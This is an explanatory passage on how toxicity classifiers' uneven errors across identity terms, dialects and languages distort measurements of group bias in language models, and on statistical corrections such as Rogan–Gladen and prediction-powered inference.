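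They also question whether equal scores are the right goal. A model that writes equally toxic text about every group has no gap in scores, but no company would want to release it. Equal amounts of negative text may not do equal harm either, because people more readily remember claims that confirm a stereotype they already hold. On this argument, ten insults about a widely stereotyped group could do more damage than ten about a group that is not.

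Switching to a better-targeted measure has a drawback, according to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. Toxicity classifiers exist in many languages, but they differ from one another and their makers often update them, so results can be hard to repeat. The regard classifier doesn't change, which makes studies easier to compare, but it becomes less reliable as the texts it scores differ more from its training data.

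People who test commercial systems have similar doubts. All 12 whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had rejected at least one public test or tool because it didn't suit their needs. One had looked at a Jigsaw dataset meant for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. The same person complained that after a test "you end up with a number" and must then decide when that number is a problem. Twelve interviews can't show how common these complaints are, and few of the people invited agreed to take part.

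A small gap between the toxicity scores of text about different groups isn't good evidence that a model is unbiased, because much biased text is polite. The size of the gap also doesn't show how biased the model is overall. The validity objection is convincing against both of these common uses of toxicity scores. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that a model insults one group more often than another, as long as the insults are really aimed at that group.

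Researchers can often check by hand whether the texts a classifier flags are hostile to the group they describe. BOLD's classifier flagged only about 33 texts about African Americans, so one person could read them all in a few minutes and set aside any that insult somebody else. To find politely worded hostility, that person would also have to read a sample of the texts the classifier didn't flag, and this sample would probably need to be much larger.

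## Classifier errors that fall unevenly on groups

The classifier also flags some texts that aren't toxic. These mistakes distort a comparison between groups when the classifier makes them more often for one group than another, which is called differential error. The best-known source of this error is identity terms, words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

### How the word "gay" came to raise a score

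Dixon and colleagues found that early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the Wikipedia comments used to train the classifier, where some identity terms appeared far more often in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones.

| Term | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
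|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, the same share as in the general test set. Its values are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

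If more than half of the comments containing the word "gay" are toxic, raising the scores of all comments with that word brings them closer to the labels on average. The classifier would be more accurate if it could distinguish insults from plain descriptions, but it had too few harmless examples to learn the difference. Comments that mentioned heterosexuals were less toxic than average. A researcher who compared texts about gay and straight people could therefore find a gap in toxicity scores even if the language model wrote about both equally politely.

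Dixon and colleagues supplied the missing harmless examples by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to bring the toxic share for each of the worst-affected terms back to the average. Encyclopedia articles are seldom abusive, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were non-toxic. The passages also had to match the comments in length. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if all the added passages had been long, the classifier would still have treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity in short comments.

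They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" (not toxic) and "I hate all [term]" (toxic). For each term *t*, they compared its false-positive rate with the overall rate, then added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

Adding passages that contained identity terms to the training data lowered the total unevenness in the classifier's errors by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead raised it by about 5%, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The remedy took little effort, but more than two-thirds of the unevenness remained.

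### Three rankings

A false-positive rate depends on the threshold, so a classifier can look fair at a threshold of 0.8 and unfair at 0.5. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by checking only how a classifier ranks texts. Its three main measures are versions of the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

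Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these invented scores.

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about gay people | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.60 |
| Other comments (the "background") | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.05 |

Each measure takes one pair of toxic comments and one pair of non-toxic comments, which makes four comparisons.

| Measure | Ranking, highest score first | Comparisons in the right order |
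|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC: toxic and non-toxic comments about the group | toxic 0.95, toxic 0.80, non-toxic 0.75, non-toxic 0.60 | 4 of 4 (1.0) |
| Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC: toxic background comments and non-toxic comments about the group | toxic 0.85, **non-toxic 0.75**, toxic 0.70, non-toxic 0.60 | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC: non-toxic background comments and toxic comments about the group | toxic 0.95, toxic 0.80, non-toxic 0.10, non-toxic 0.05 | 4 of 4 (1.0) |

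Testing this classifier only on comments about gay people would reveal no problem, because it ranks those four comments perfectly. But in the BPSN ranking, a harmless comment about gay people (0.75) scores higher than an insult to somebody else (0.70), so any threshold low enough to catch the insult also flags the harmless comment. A low BNSP AUC would indicate the opposite error, in which attacks on the group score lower than harmless comments about other things.

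Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to the first version of Perspective and to a later one that Jigsaw had trained with Dixon and colleagues' remedy. The later version's BPSN AUC was considerably higher on the artificial sentences.

| Term | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence from the background more than half the time. Yet the subgroup AUC in that version was at least 0.98 for all three terms.

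A good AUC doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of mean scores. If harmless texts about one group all score 0.2, harmless texts about another all score 0.1, and every toxic text scores above 0.8, then all three AUCs are perfect, but the first group's harmless texts score twice as high as the second's. Something like this happened with the word "black" in the later version of Perspective. All three AUCs rounded to 1.0, but another of Borkan and colleagues' measures implies that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless background sentence about 82% of the time.

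Borkan and colleagues had people label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the groups mentioned. They found that classifier errors were more uneven on these comments than on the artificial sentences, especially for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. Jigsaw's remedy of adding harmless examples helped mainly with short comments, and it didn't help groups for which Jigsaw had added none, such as Black and Asian people. The imbalance that caused the original problem was also present in this collection, where 28% of the comments about gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

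Other studies found similar errors by changing one part of a sentence. *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, tested 198 phrases. Perspective gave a sentence 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man". *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared "You're white" with "You're black". Perspective scored them 0.25 and 0.43, and Detoxify's Unbiased version scored them 0.25 and 0.89.

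*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example closer to the comparison of Muslim and Christian neighbours. Unitary's toxic-bert classifier scored a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman 0.68, and 0.90 when the man was a Muslim. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second. People choose examples like these because they are striking, so the examples show that the error exists but not how common it is.

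However, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested Detoxify on transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish speech recordings and found a lower false-positive rate when the speaker mentioned a social group than when they didn't. A simple list of offensive words produced more false positives when a group was mentioned. The Detoxify result suggests that identity terms don't generally raise its false-positive rate. But the result combines all groups, and a bias test that compares Muslims and Christians, for example, needs the error rates for the two groups to match. Those rates could differ even if both are low.

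### Dialect

A classifier's errors can also fall unevenly across groups when the text names no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary way to say the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that paid raters had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. It wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English (their term for the dialect associated with white Americans). A second classifier, trained on another collection, wrongly labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned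 English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

Oddly, Sap and colleagues' first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). Its accuracy and false positive rate on African American English can both be right only if raters had labelled at least about 88% of those tweets offensive, which left few non-offensive tweets to misclassify. Accuracy again hides the false positives, and the raters may also have been wrong to label so many of the tweets offensive.

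Sap and colleagues asked new raters whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Raters given no further information answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. When raters saw an estimate of the tweet's dialect, this fell to 33.1%. The instructions also told them that certain words are usually harmless in that dialect, so some of the drop may come from raters following the instructions. Still, if raters who don't know the dialect mislabel harmless tweets as offensive, the published false-positive rates are probably too low, because flagging those tweets counts as correct.

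It is less clear how much this affects Perspective. Its toxicity score had a correlation of 0.45 with African American English in one of Sap and colleagues' labelled collections, but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The labelled collections contain a lot of abuse and may exaggerate the problem in everyday writing.

Newer tests suggest that toxicity classifiers still give higher scores to African American English. Resende and colleagues found that "I can't forget you" scored 0.04 on Perspective and 0.03 on Detoxify, while "Cant fuhgit you" scored 0.24 and 0.76. In larger collections, expressions from African American English raised the scores of most of the tools they tested, more so in tweets and YouTube videos than in interviews. Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, and got mean scores of 0.28 and 0.15. Ghimire's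 test is weak because the tweets were about different things and nobody checked whether any of them were toxic.

### Language

Perspective scores text in more than 20 languages, and it gave German text much higher toxicity scores. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that moderators who relied on it would remove about four times as many German tweets as they would if they scored English translations of the same tweets.

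Nogara and colleagues' main test used tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 after machine translation into English. A translation program might tone down swear words, so they also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. The original Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German.

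No particular words explained the difference. Perspective repeatedly returned the same few exact scores for German tweets, and the ten most common made up more than 10% of the total. This looks more like a technical fault than bias learned from prejudiced comments, but nobody outside Jigsaw could examine the classifier to find the cause.

A fault like this would mislead anyone who compared a language model's German and English continuations. A comparison of two groups within German could also mislead, even though both groups' scores would be too high, because the effect of an identity term varies by language. AlgorithmWatch scored a two-sentence comment that ended "This is my story, as a gay man" and got 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. The differences between groups were largest in German.

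### Attacks that score too low

Classifiers can score harmless mentions of a group too high and attacks on the same group too low. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services and found that they flagged too much harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. The implicit hate that the services missed was especially likely to be aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

Both errors could come from relying on identity terms. One sentence in ToxiGen claims that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist but contains no slur and names no race, so a classifier that reacts mainly to words like "black" could miss it. Nogara and colleagues describe research on German Telegram messages that found that well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered Perspective's scores.

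A model that often writes warmly about gay people, using the word "gay", could get a higher toxicity score than one that insinuates something nasty about them without naming them. Not every test finds such a pattern. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work by Röttger and colleagues, in which Perspective sometimes flagged too much text about particular groups but had no systematic bias against any. Those tests did not cover implicit hate or dialect.

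### False positives in what language models write

Most of this evidence concerns text written by people. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) looked for the same errors in text written by a language model. They trained the model on a large collection of web pages, had it continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the continuations but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5.

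Some of those continuations may have been scored correctly. As a rough check, one member of the team read 50 random continuations and judged 16 (32%) to be false positives, 17 (34%) unclear and 17 (34%) toxic. With one reader and such a small sample, these percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. Even so, a classifier that was clearly right about only a third of these texts is a poor basis for conclusions about how a model treats gay people.

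Welbl and colleagues then tried to make the model less toxic by removing from its training data every web page that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the pages. After filtering, the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations, and the share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model wrote much less toxic text, so mistakes probably made up more of the remaining flags. The shares could therefore have risen even if the model wrote no more about either group.

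Human ratings support that explanation. After the strongest filtering, people judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. One, which scored 0.80, recommended a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break". Others were unrelated to any group, including a description of a Belgian-style beer that scored 0.90. Current models seldom write anything toxic unless a prompt elicits it, so they are probably closer to the filtered model than to the original. A classifier may well be wrong about most of the few texts it flags in their output.

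When Welbl and colleagues used tweets in two dialects as prompts, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability, as measured by the classifier, was 0.72 for African American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect gave average scores of 0.11 and 0.10, which suggests that the difference came from classifier error.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because toxicity probability magnifies small differences. If all the prompts are equally risky, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 over 25 continuations per prompt correspond to flagging only about 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations. The human averages had standard errors of 4 and 2 percentage points, so the study was far too small to confirm or rule out a difference of 1.5 points.

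### What detoxifying costs minority groups

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to change what a model writes, which builds the classifier's errors into the model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxifying methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 20 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

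One detoxification method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, multiplied the perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups. Another method has an adjustable strength. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but people who compared continuations also found that every detoxified version tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

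Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of damage when they filtered the training data. Their original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but the models trained on filtered data were worse at predicting the sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups in BOLD, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

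These measures can also miss a serious problem, as Welbl and colleagues show with a short proof. Suppose a filter blocks text about actresses but lets through at least a tiny fraction ε of it. For a text of *n* tokens, the filter can raise the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by no more than

−ln(ε) / *n*.

If the filter passes only one such text in 100 million, the limit for a 100-token text is 18.4 / 100, or about 0.18. The original model's loss on these sentences was about 3.4, so a model that almost never wrote about actresses could have only a slightly higher loss.

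A bias test based on toxicity wouldn't detect this damage and might even give the model a better score for it. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam. If a tester gave such a chatbot prompts about a Muslim neighbour and a Christian neighbour, it would write nothing toxic about the Muslim, and the toxicity gap would suggest that it favoured Muslims.

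### Hiding the group's name

A tester can try to prevent identity-term errors by hiding the group's name before scoring, as Dhamala and colleagues did when they replaced names in BOLD's prompts with "XYZ". The classifier's reaction to the hidden names therefore did not cause the gaps they reported. The method is simple, and any effect of "XYZ" itself should be much the same for every group.

How well it works depends on the sentence, as these invented texts about a Muslim show.

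| Original text | With the name hidden | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup" | "My XYZ neighbour brought us soup" | A word that could wrongly raise the score is gone |
| "He walks to the mosque before dawn during Ramadan" | No change | The text still reveals his religion |
| "Muslims are filthy liars" | "XYZ are filthy liars" | The insult is still obvious |
| "With a Muslim next door, I check under my car every morning" | "With an XYZ next door, I check under my car every morning" | The accusation of terrorism is gone |

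Hiding a list of identity terms doesn't remove every clue to a group. Borkan and colleagues had people label the groups in real comments partly because a list would miss phrases such as "same-sex marriage". Pronouns still reveal gender, and dialect remains in sentences such as "I saw his ass yesterday", which contains no identity term to hide. Hiding terms only in the prompt also leaves any that the model adds in its continuation.

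The last text is the more serious problem because its hostility depends on a stereotype about Muslims and is lost when the word is hidden. Hiding the group's name therefore removes some false positives but also makes the classifier miss some real attacks, the ones that depend most on prejudice against that group.

A useful alternative is to swap the names. The tester scores each text as written, then again with "Christian" in place of "Muslim" or the reverse, and measures how much the score changes. For the soup sentence, any large change is an error. For the sentence about the car, a lower score after the swap would be correct, because no common stereotype makes the Christian version an accusation. The tester can't distinguish these two cases from the scores alone, but can use the scores to find the texts that a person needs to read.

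## How classifier error changes a comparison between groups

Uneven classifier errors distort a comparison between groups by an amount that depends on how much of the text is toxic. When toxic text is rare, a small difference in false-positive rates can affect the comparison more than real differences in how the language model writes about each group.

### What makes up a flagged share

Every flag falls on either a toxic text or a non-toxic one. If *p* is a group's base rate, the classifier flags a share TPR of the toxic texts, which make up *p* of the total. It also flags a share FPR of the non-toxic texts, which make up the other 1 − *p*. The group's flagged share *q* is therefore

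*q* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a model writes 10,000 continuations about Christians and 10,000 about Muslims, and 1% of each set is toxic. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic texts about either group. But it wrongly flags 0.5% of the non-toxic texts about Christians and 2% of those about Muslims, perhaps because the word "Muslim" raises the score.

| | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
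| Toxic texts | 100 | 100 |
| Flags on toxic texts | 80 | 80 |
| Non-toxic texts | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Flags on non-toxic texts | 49.5 | 198 |
| Flagged share | 1.295% | 2.78% |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would report that the model writes toxic text about Muslims 2.1 times as often as about Christians, when there is no difference. A significance test wouldn't expose the error. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which presents software for analysing misclassified data, warns that bigger samples don't easily overcome this kind of error. With a million continuations per group, the ratio would still be 2.1, with a smaller margin of error.

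The same error rates can also reverse a real difference or hide one.

| True base rate, Christians | True base rate, Muslims | Flagged share, Christians | Flagged share, Muslims | Effect of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.295% | 2.78% | Invent a gap |
| 2% | 1% | 2.09% | 2.78% | Reverse a gap |
| 2.87% | 1% | 2.78% | 2.78% | Hide a gap |

In the second row, the model writes toxic text about Christians twice as often as about Muslims, but the measured rate is still higher for Muslims. In the last row, the true rate for Christians is almost three times the rate for Muslims, but the measured rates are the same.

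None of this happens if the classifier has the same TPR and the same FPR for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then gives

*q*₂ − *q*₁ = (TPR − FPR) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

If a classifier has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for both groups, the measured difference between them is smaller than the real one but has the same sign, as long as TPR is higher than FPR. This is true of any classifier better than guessing. Classifier error distorts ratios more than differences. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, base rates of 2% and 1% become flagged shares of 3.56% and 2.78%. The difference shrinks only from 1 percentage point to 0.78, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.3, because false positives add almost 2 points to each group's share.

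Classifier errors can make a relationship appear that isn't detectable in human labels. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) give an example in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, contrary to what they describe as a widespread belief that such errors only make real effects look smaller. They used 448,000 news comments that people had labelled by hand. Perspective labelled about 92% of them correctly, but it was more likely to mistakenly label a comment toxic if the comment disclosed someone's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes seemed slightly less toxic when the researchers used Perspective's labels, but they could detect no such relationship with the human labels.

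In a review of 48 studies that used trained classifiers to sort text, 85% reported how well the classifier performed, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

### Why false positives take over when toxic text is rare

The equation multiplies FPR by 1 − *p* and TPR by *p*, so at a base rate of 1%, a one-point difference in FPR between the groups changes the gap 99 times as much as a one-point difference in TPR. If the classifier caught 80% of the toxic texts about Christians but only 40% of those about Muslims, the lower TPR would reduce the flagged share for Muslims by only 0.4 points. Raising a group's FPR from 0.5% to 2% would add about 1.5 points to its flagged share.

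The next table keeps the error rates from the example and changes only the base rate, which is always the same for both groups.

| True base rate in both groups | Flagged share, Christians | Flagged share, Muslims | Ratio | Share of flags about Muslims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.45% | 9.80% | 1.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 1.295% | 2.78% | 2.1 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 0.58% | 2.08% | 3.6 | 96% |

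As toxic text disappears, the ratio approaches 4, which is the classifier's false positive rate for one group (2%) divided by its rate for the other (0.5%). The result then depends almost entirely on how the classifier treats non-toxic sentences about each group, rather than on the language model's toxicity.

If a company makes each new model less toxic and every model treats the two groups alike, the measured ratio will rise from 1.2 to 3.6 as the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Someone tracking bias over time could easily mistake this rise for evidence that the safety training that removed most of the toxicity also made the bias worse.

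Classifier error can also distort comparisons of mean scores. If *p* is the proportion of a group's texts that are toxic, the group's mean score is *p* times the mean score of its toxic texts, plus (1 − *p*) times the mean score of its non-toxic texts. Suppose 1% of the texts about each group are toxic and score 0.8 on average, while the non-toxic texts average 0.02 for one group and 0.04 for the other. The group means are then 0.028 and 0.048, a ratio of 1.7, even if every non-toxic text scores far below the threshold.

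### BOLD's check against human labels

To correct a gap between groups, a researcher needs the classifier's error rates, which BOLD appears to provide. Dhamala and colleagues took 152 texts from the gender domain, hid the names, and had at least three crowd workers judge whether each text was toxic. The classifier correctly labeled 67.24% of the toxic texts and 89.02% of the non-toxic ones, giving a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 11%.

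The paper gives percentages without counts, but the following counts reproduce them, along with the reported accuracy of 80%.

| | Classifier flags the text | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters call it toxic | 39 | 19 | 58 |
| Human raters call it not toxic | 9 | 73 | 82 |
| Total | 48 | 92 | 140 |

The total is 140 instead of 152, possibly because the raters reached no majority on the other 12. (The counts also settle a small contradiction in the paper, which gives two precision figures one way round in the text and the other way round in a table. The table is right: 81% of the flagged texts were toxic.)

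The classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of all the texts in BOLD, so its FPR on the full data must be about 0.5% or less, not 11%. The TPR of 67% probably doesn't apply to the full data either. In the check, 19 of the 92 unflagged texts were toxic, and that share is probably lower among ordinary sentences, such as those about film actors.

The likely explanation is how Dhamala and colleagues chose the texts. Their sample covers the full range of classifier scores, so it must contain far more high-scoring and borderline texts than a random sample would. About 41% of the labelled texts were toxic. A sample like this helps show where a classifier goes wrong, but the error rates measured on it apply only to that sample.

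*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, also used its classifier's output to choose which reports to check. It allowed for this by weighting each checked report according to its chance of selection. A weighted version of BOLD's check might have given usable error rates for texts about actors and actresses, but it wouldn't have given any for racial or religious groups, because the check covered only the gender domain.

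If the classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of the 19,224 texts in the gender domain, it flagged at most 96, and the sample contains 48 of them, or at least half. So roughly four in five of the flags in that domain were probably right. That is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the flags were equally reliable for men and women, let alone for African and European Americans.

### The standard correction

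A researcher who does know the error rates can rearrange the equation to recover the base rate:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In the example, it gives the correct rate for both groups if we use each group's own error rates. The result is (1.295 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 1%, for Christians and (2.78 − 2) / (80 − 2), also 1%, for Muslims.

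But many researchers validate a classifier on one mixed sample and get a single pair of error rates for both groups. In this example, the pooled false positive rate would be 1.25%, halfway between the two groups' rates.

| | Christians | Muslims | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 1.295% | 2.78% | 1.49 points | 2.1 |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1 |
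| Corrected with pooled rates | 0.06% | 1.94% | 1.89 points | 34 |

The pooled correction widens the false difference between the groups, raising the ratio from 2.1 to 34. A researcher who applied it would get a much less accurate result than one who ignored the errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem when one language model grades the answers of two others. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates introduces a bias that grows as the judge's TPR − FPR gets smaller. In a simulation where TPR − FPR was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, this shared correction made the comparison more biased than leaving it uncorrected. In a test with real biology questions, the shared correction led to the wrong model being rated more accurate, with high confidence.

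Using separate rates for each group solves this problem, but the researcher has to know them very precisely. Suppose she estimates the FPR for Muslims from 1,000 non-toxic texts, and the classifier flags 20 of them. Her estimate is 2%, with a margin of error that extends from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Putting those two limits into the formula gives a base rate between 2.1% and slightly below zero. To narrow the margin to ±0.2 points, she would need about 19,000 non-toxic texts, more than the model wrote about Muslims. *Counting the Uncounted* describes this as a known failure of the formula, in which uncertainty about false positives outweighs everything else.

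With the error rates from BOLD's check, the formula gives a base rate of about −19% for both African Americans and European Americans. A negative rate is impossible, so this result is obviously wrong. A pooled error rate that is only slightly wrong is more likely to mislead, because the results still look reasonable.

The formula also fails when the classifier flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model used to check conversations between customers and automated agents caught about a fifth of the known types of fault and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper argues that a flagged share near zero gives almost no information about the true rate unless people have also checked some of the conversations. The same caution applies to the tiny toxicity gaps between groups in recent models, because classifiers miss much implicit hostility.

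### Splitting a measured gap into its parts

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, give an exact way to separate a real difference from the effects of classifier error. They studied patterns in online discussions, such as whether replies deeper in a thread are more toxic, using 1.25 million news comments with human labels. Their result also covers a simple difference between two groups. Let TPR and FPR be the rates for all the texts together, and let the numbers 1 and 2 mark each group's own rates. The measured gap *q*₂ − *q*₁ is then the sum of three parts:

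- the real gap, shrunk: (TPR − FPR) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)
- uneven false positives: (1 − *p*₂) × (FPR₂ − FPR) − (1 − *p*₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR)
- uneven true positives: *p*₂ × (TPR₂ − TPR) − *p*₁ × (TPR₁ − TPR)

For example, a model might write toxic text roughly 2% of the time for Christians (group 1) and 1% of the time for Muslims (group 2).

| Part | Contribution to the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Real gap, shrunk | −0.79 points |
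| Uneven false positives | +1.48 points |
| Uneven true positives | 0 |
| Measured gap | +0.69 points |

Only error rates that differ between the groups can reverse the real gap, because shrinking it does not change its sign. The pooled correction makes the estimate worse because it divides all three parts by TPR − FPR, here about 0.79. This restores the real gap to its full size of −1 point but also inflates the false-positive part from 1.48 to 1.88 points.

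Similarly, in real comments, the share that humans labelled toxic fell by 0.12 points with each level of reply, while the share labelled toxic by Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, rose by 0.93 points. Uneven false positives accounted for 90% of the discrepancy, mainly because the model over-flagged comments containing the word "you". Correcting with pooled error rates raised the false increase to 2.02 points. When Yue and Vance repeated this kind of correction across many classifiers, collections and patterns, it moved the result further from the human one in 56% of cases.

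A simple test for uneven false positives is to compare the groups using only texts that people have judged non-toxic. Any gap that remains must come from the classifier or from mistakes in the human labels. In the running example, the classifier would flag 0.5% of the non-toxic texts about Christians and 2% of those about Muslims. The test suits language models because nearly everything they write is non-toxic, so it is easy to find enough texts.

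### Why high agreement doesn't rule out a false gap

Researchers usually defend a classifier by reporting how well it agrees with people. Yue and Vance prove that this overall agreement puts almost no constraint on a comparison between groups, because it reflects only how many mistakes the classifier makes, and the gap between groups depends on which group those mistakes affect.

A classifier can agree closely with the correct labels and still show a large difference between groups that are equally often the subject of toxic texts. In the running example, 100 texts about each group are toxic, out of 20,000 texts in all. Suppose the classifier flags 200 texts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With a kappa of 0.9, the classifier makes about 20 false positives and misses about 20 toxic texts. If all the false positives are about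 Muslims and all the misses are about Christians, it flags 120 texts about Muslims and 80 about Christians, a ratio of 1.5. If the errors are reversed, the ratio is 0.67.

With a kappa of 0.5, there are 99 false positives and 99 false negatives. The classifier could flag 199 texts about Muslims and one about Christians, or the reverse, and still be 99% accurate. A kappa of 0.5 isn't low for this task. On Yue and Vance's news comments, a single human rater's agreement with the majority of the other raters was 0.43.

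These are worst cases, and real errors are rarely so one-sided. In six of the seven collections of text that Yue and Vance examined, classifiers that agreed better with people usually distorted the effect of reply depth less. But agreement was a poor way to choose between similar tools. Among seven language models set to flag as many comments as people did, the two that agreed best with the human labels distorted that effect the most.

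The comparison of news sites is the closest to a bias test, because it ranks groups by how toxic their texts are. In 74 pairs of sites, the human labels clearly showed which site had the larger share of toxic comments. Claude Haiku reversed 16 of those pairs, and a classifier trained to detect hate speech reversed 19. A version of Detoxify trained on labels from the same raters reversed only one, so some classifiers rank groups well. A single agreement figure for all the sites wouldn't have shown which pairs were reversed, but checking a classifier's errors separately for each group would.

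### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

A researcher can also have people measure directly how far off the classifier is, without using error rates. For the texts about Muslims, she could do this as follows.

1. She runs the classifier on all 10,000 texts, and it flags 2.78%.
2. She has the model write another 1,000 texts from the same prompts, and both the classifier and a panel of people label them.
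3. The classifier flags 28 of the new texts and the people call 10 toxic, so the classifier overstates the rate by 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 points.
4. She subtracts 1.8 from 2.78 and gets 0.98%, very close to the true 1%.

She then does the same for Christians. For them, the classifier would flag about 13 of the new texts, overstating the rate by 0.3 points, and the corrected rate would again be about 1%. Measuring the error separately for each group removes the false gap.

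Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out this method for means, rates and more complicated statistics. For a rate, the formula is

corrected rate = flagged share of all texts − average of (classifier's label − human label) in the sample,

where each label is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. It works however bad the classifier is, because random selection makes the errors in the sample match those in the whole collection on average.

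Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, applies the same idea when some texts have a higher chance of selection than others. A text that nobody checks keeps its predicted label *g*. A text that people do check gets the value

*g* + (*Y* − *g*) / π,

where *Y* is the human label and π is the text's known chance of selection. If people check 100 texts out of 10,000, then π is 0.01 and each mistake they find counts 100 times, because it stands in for the mistakes in texts that nobody read.

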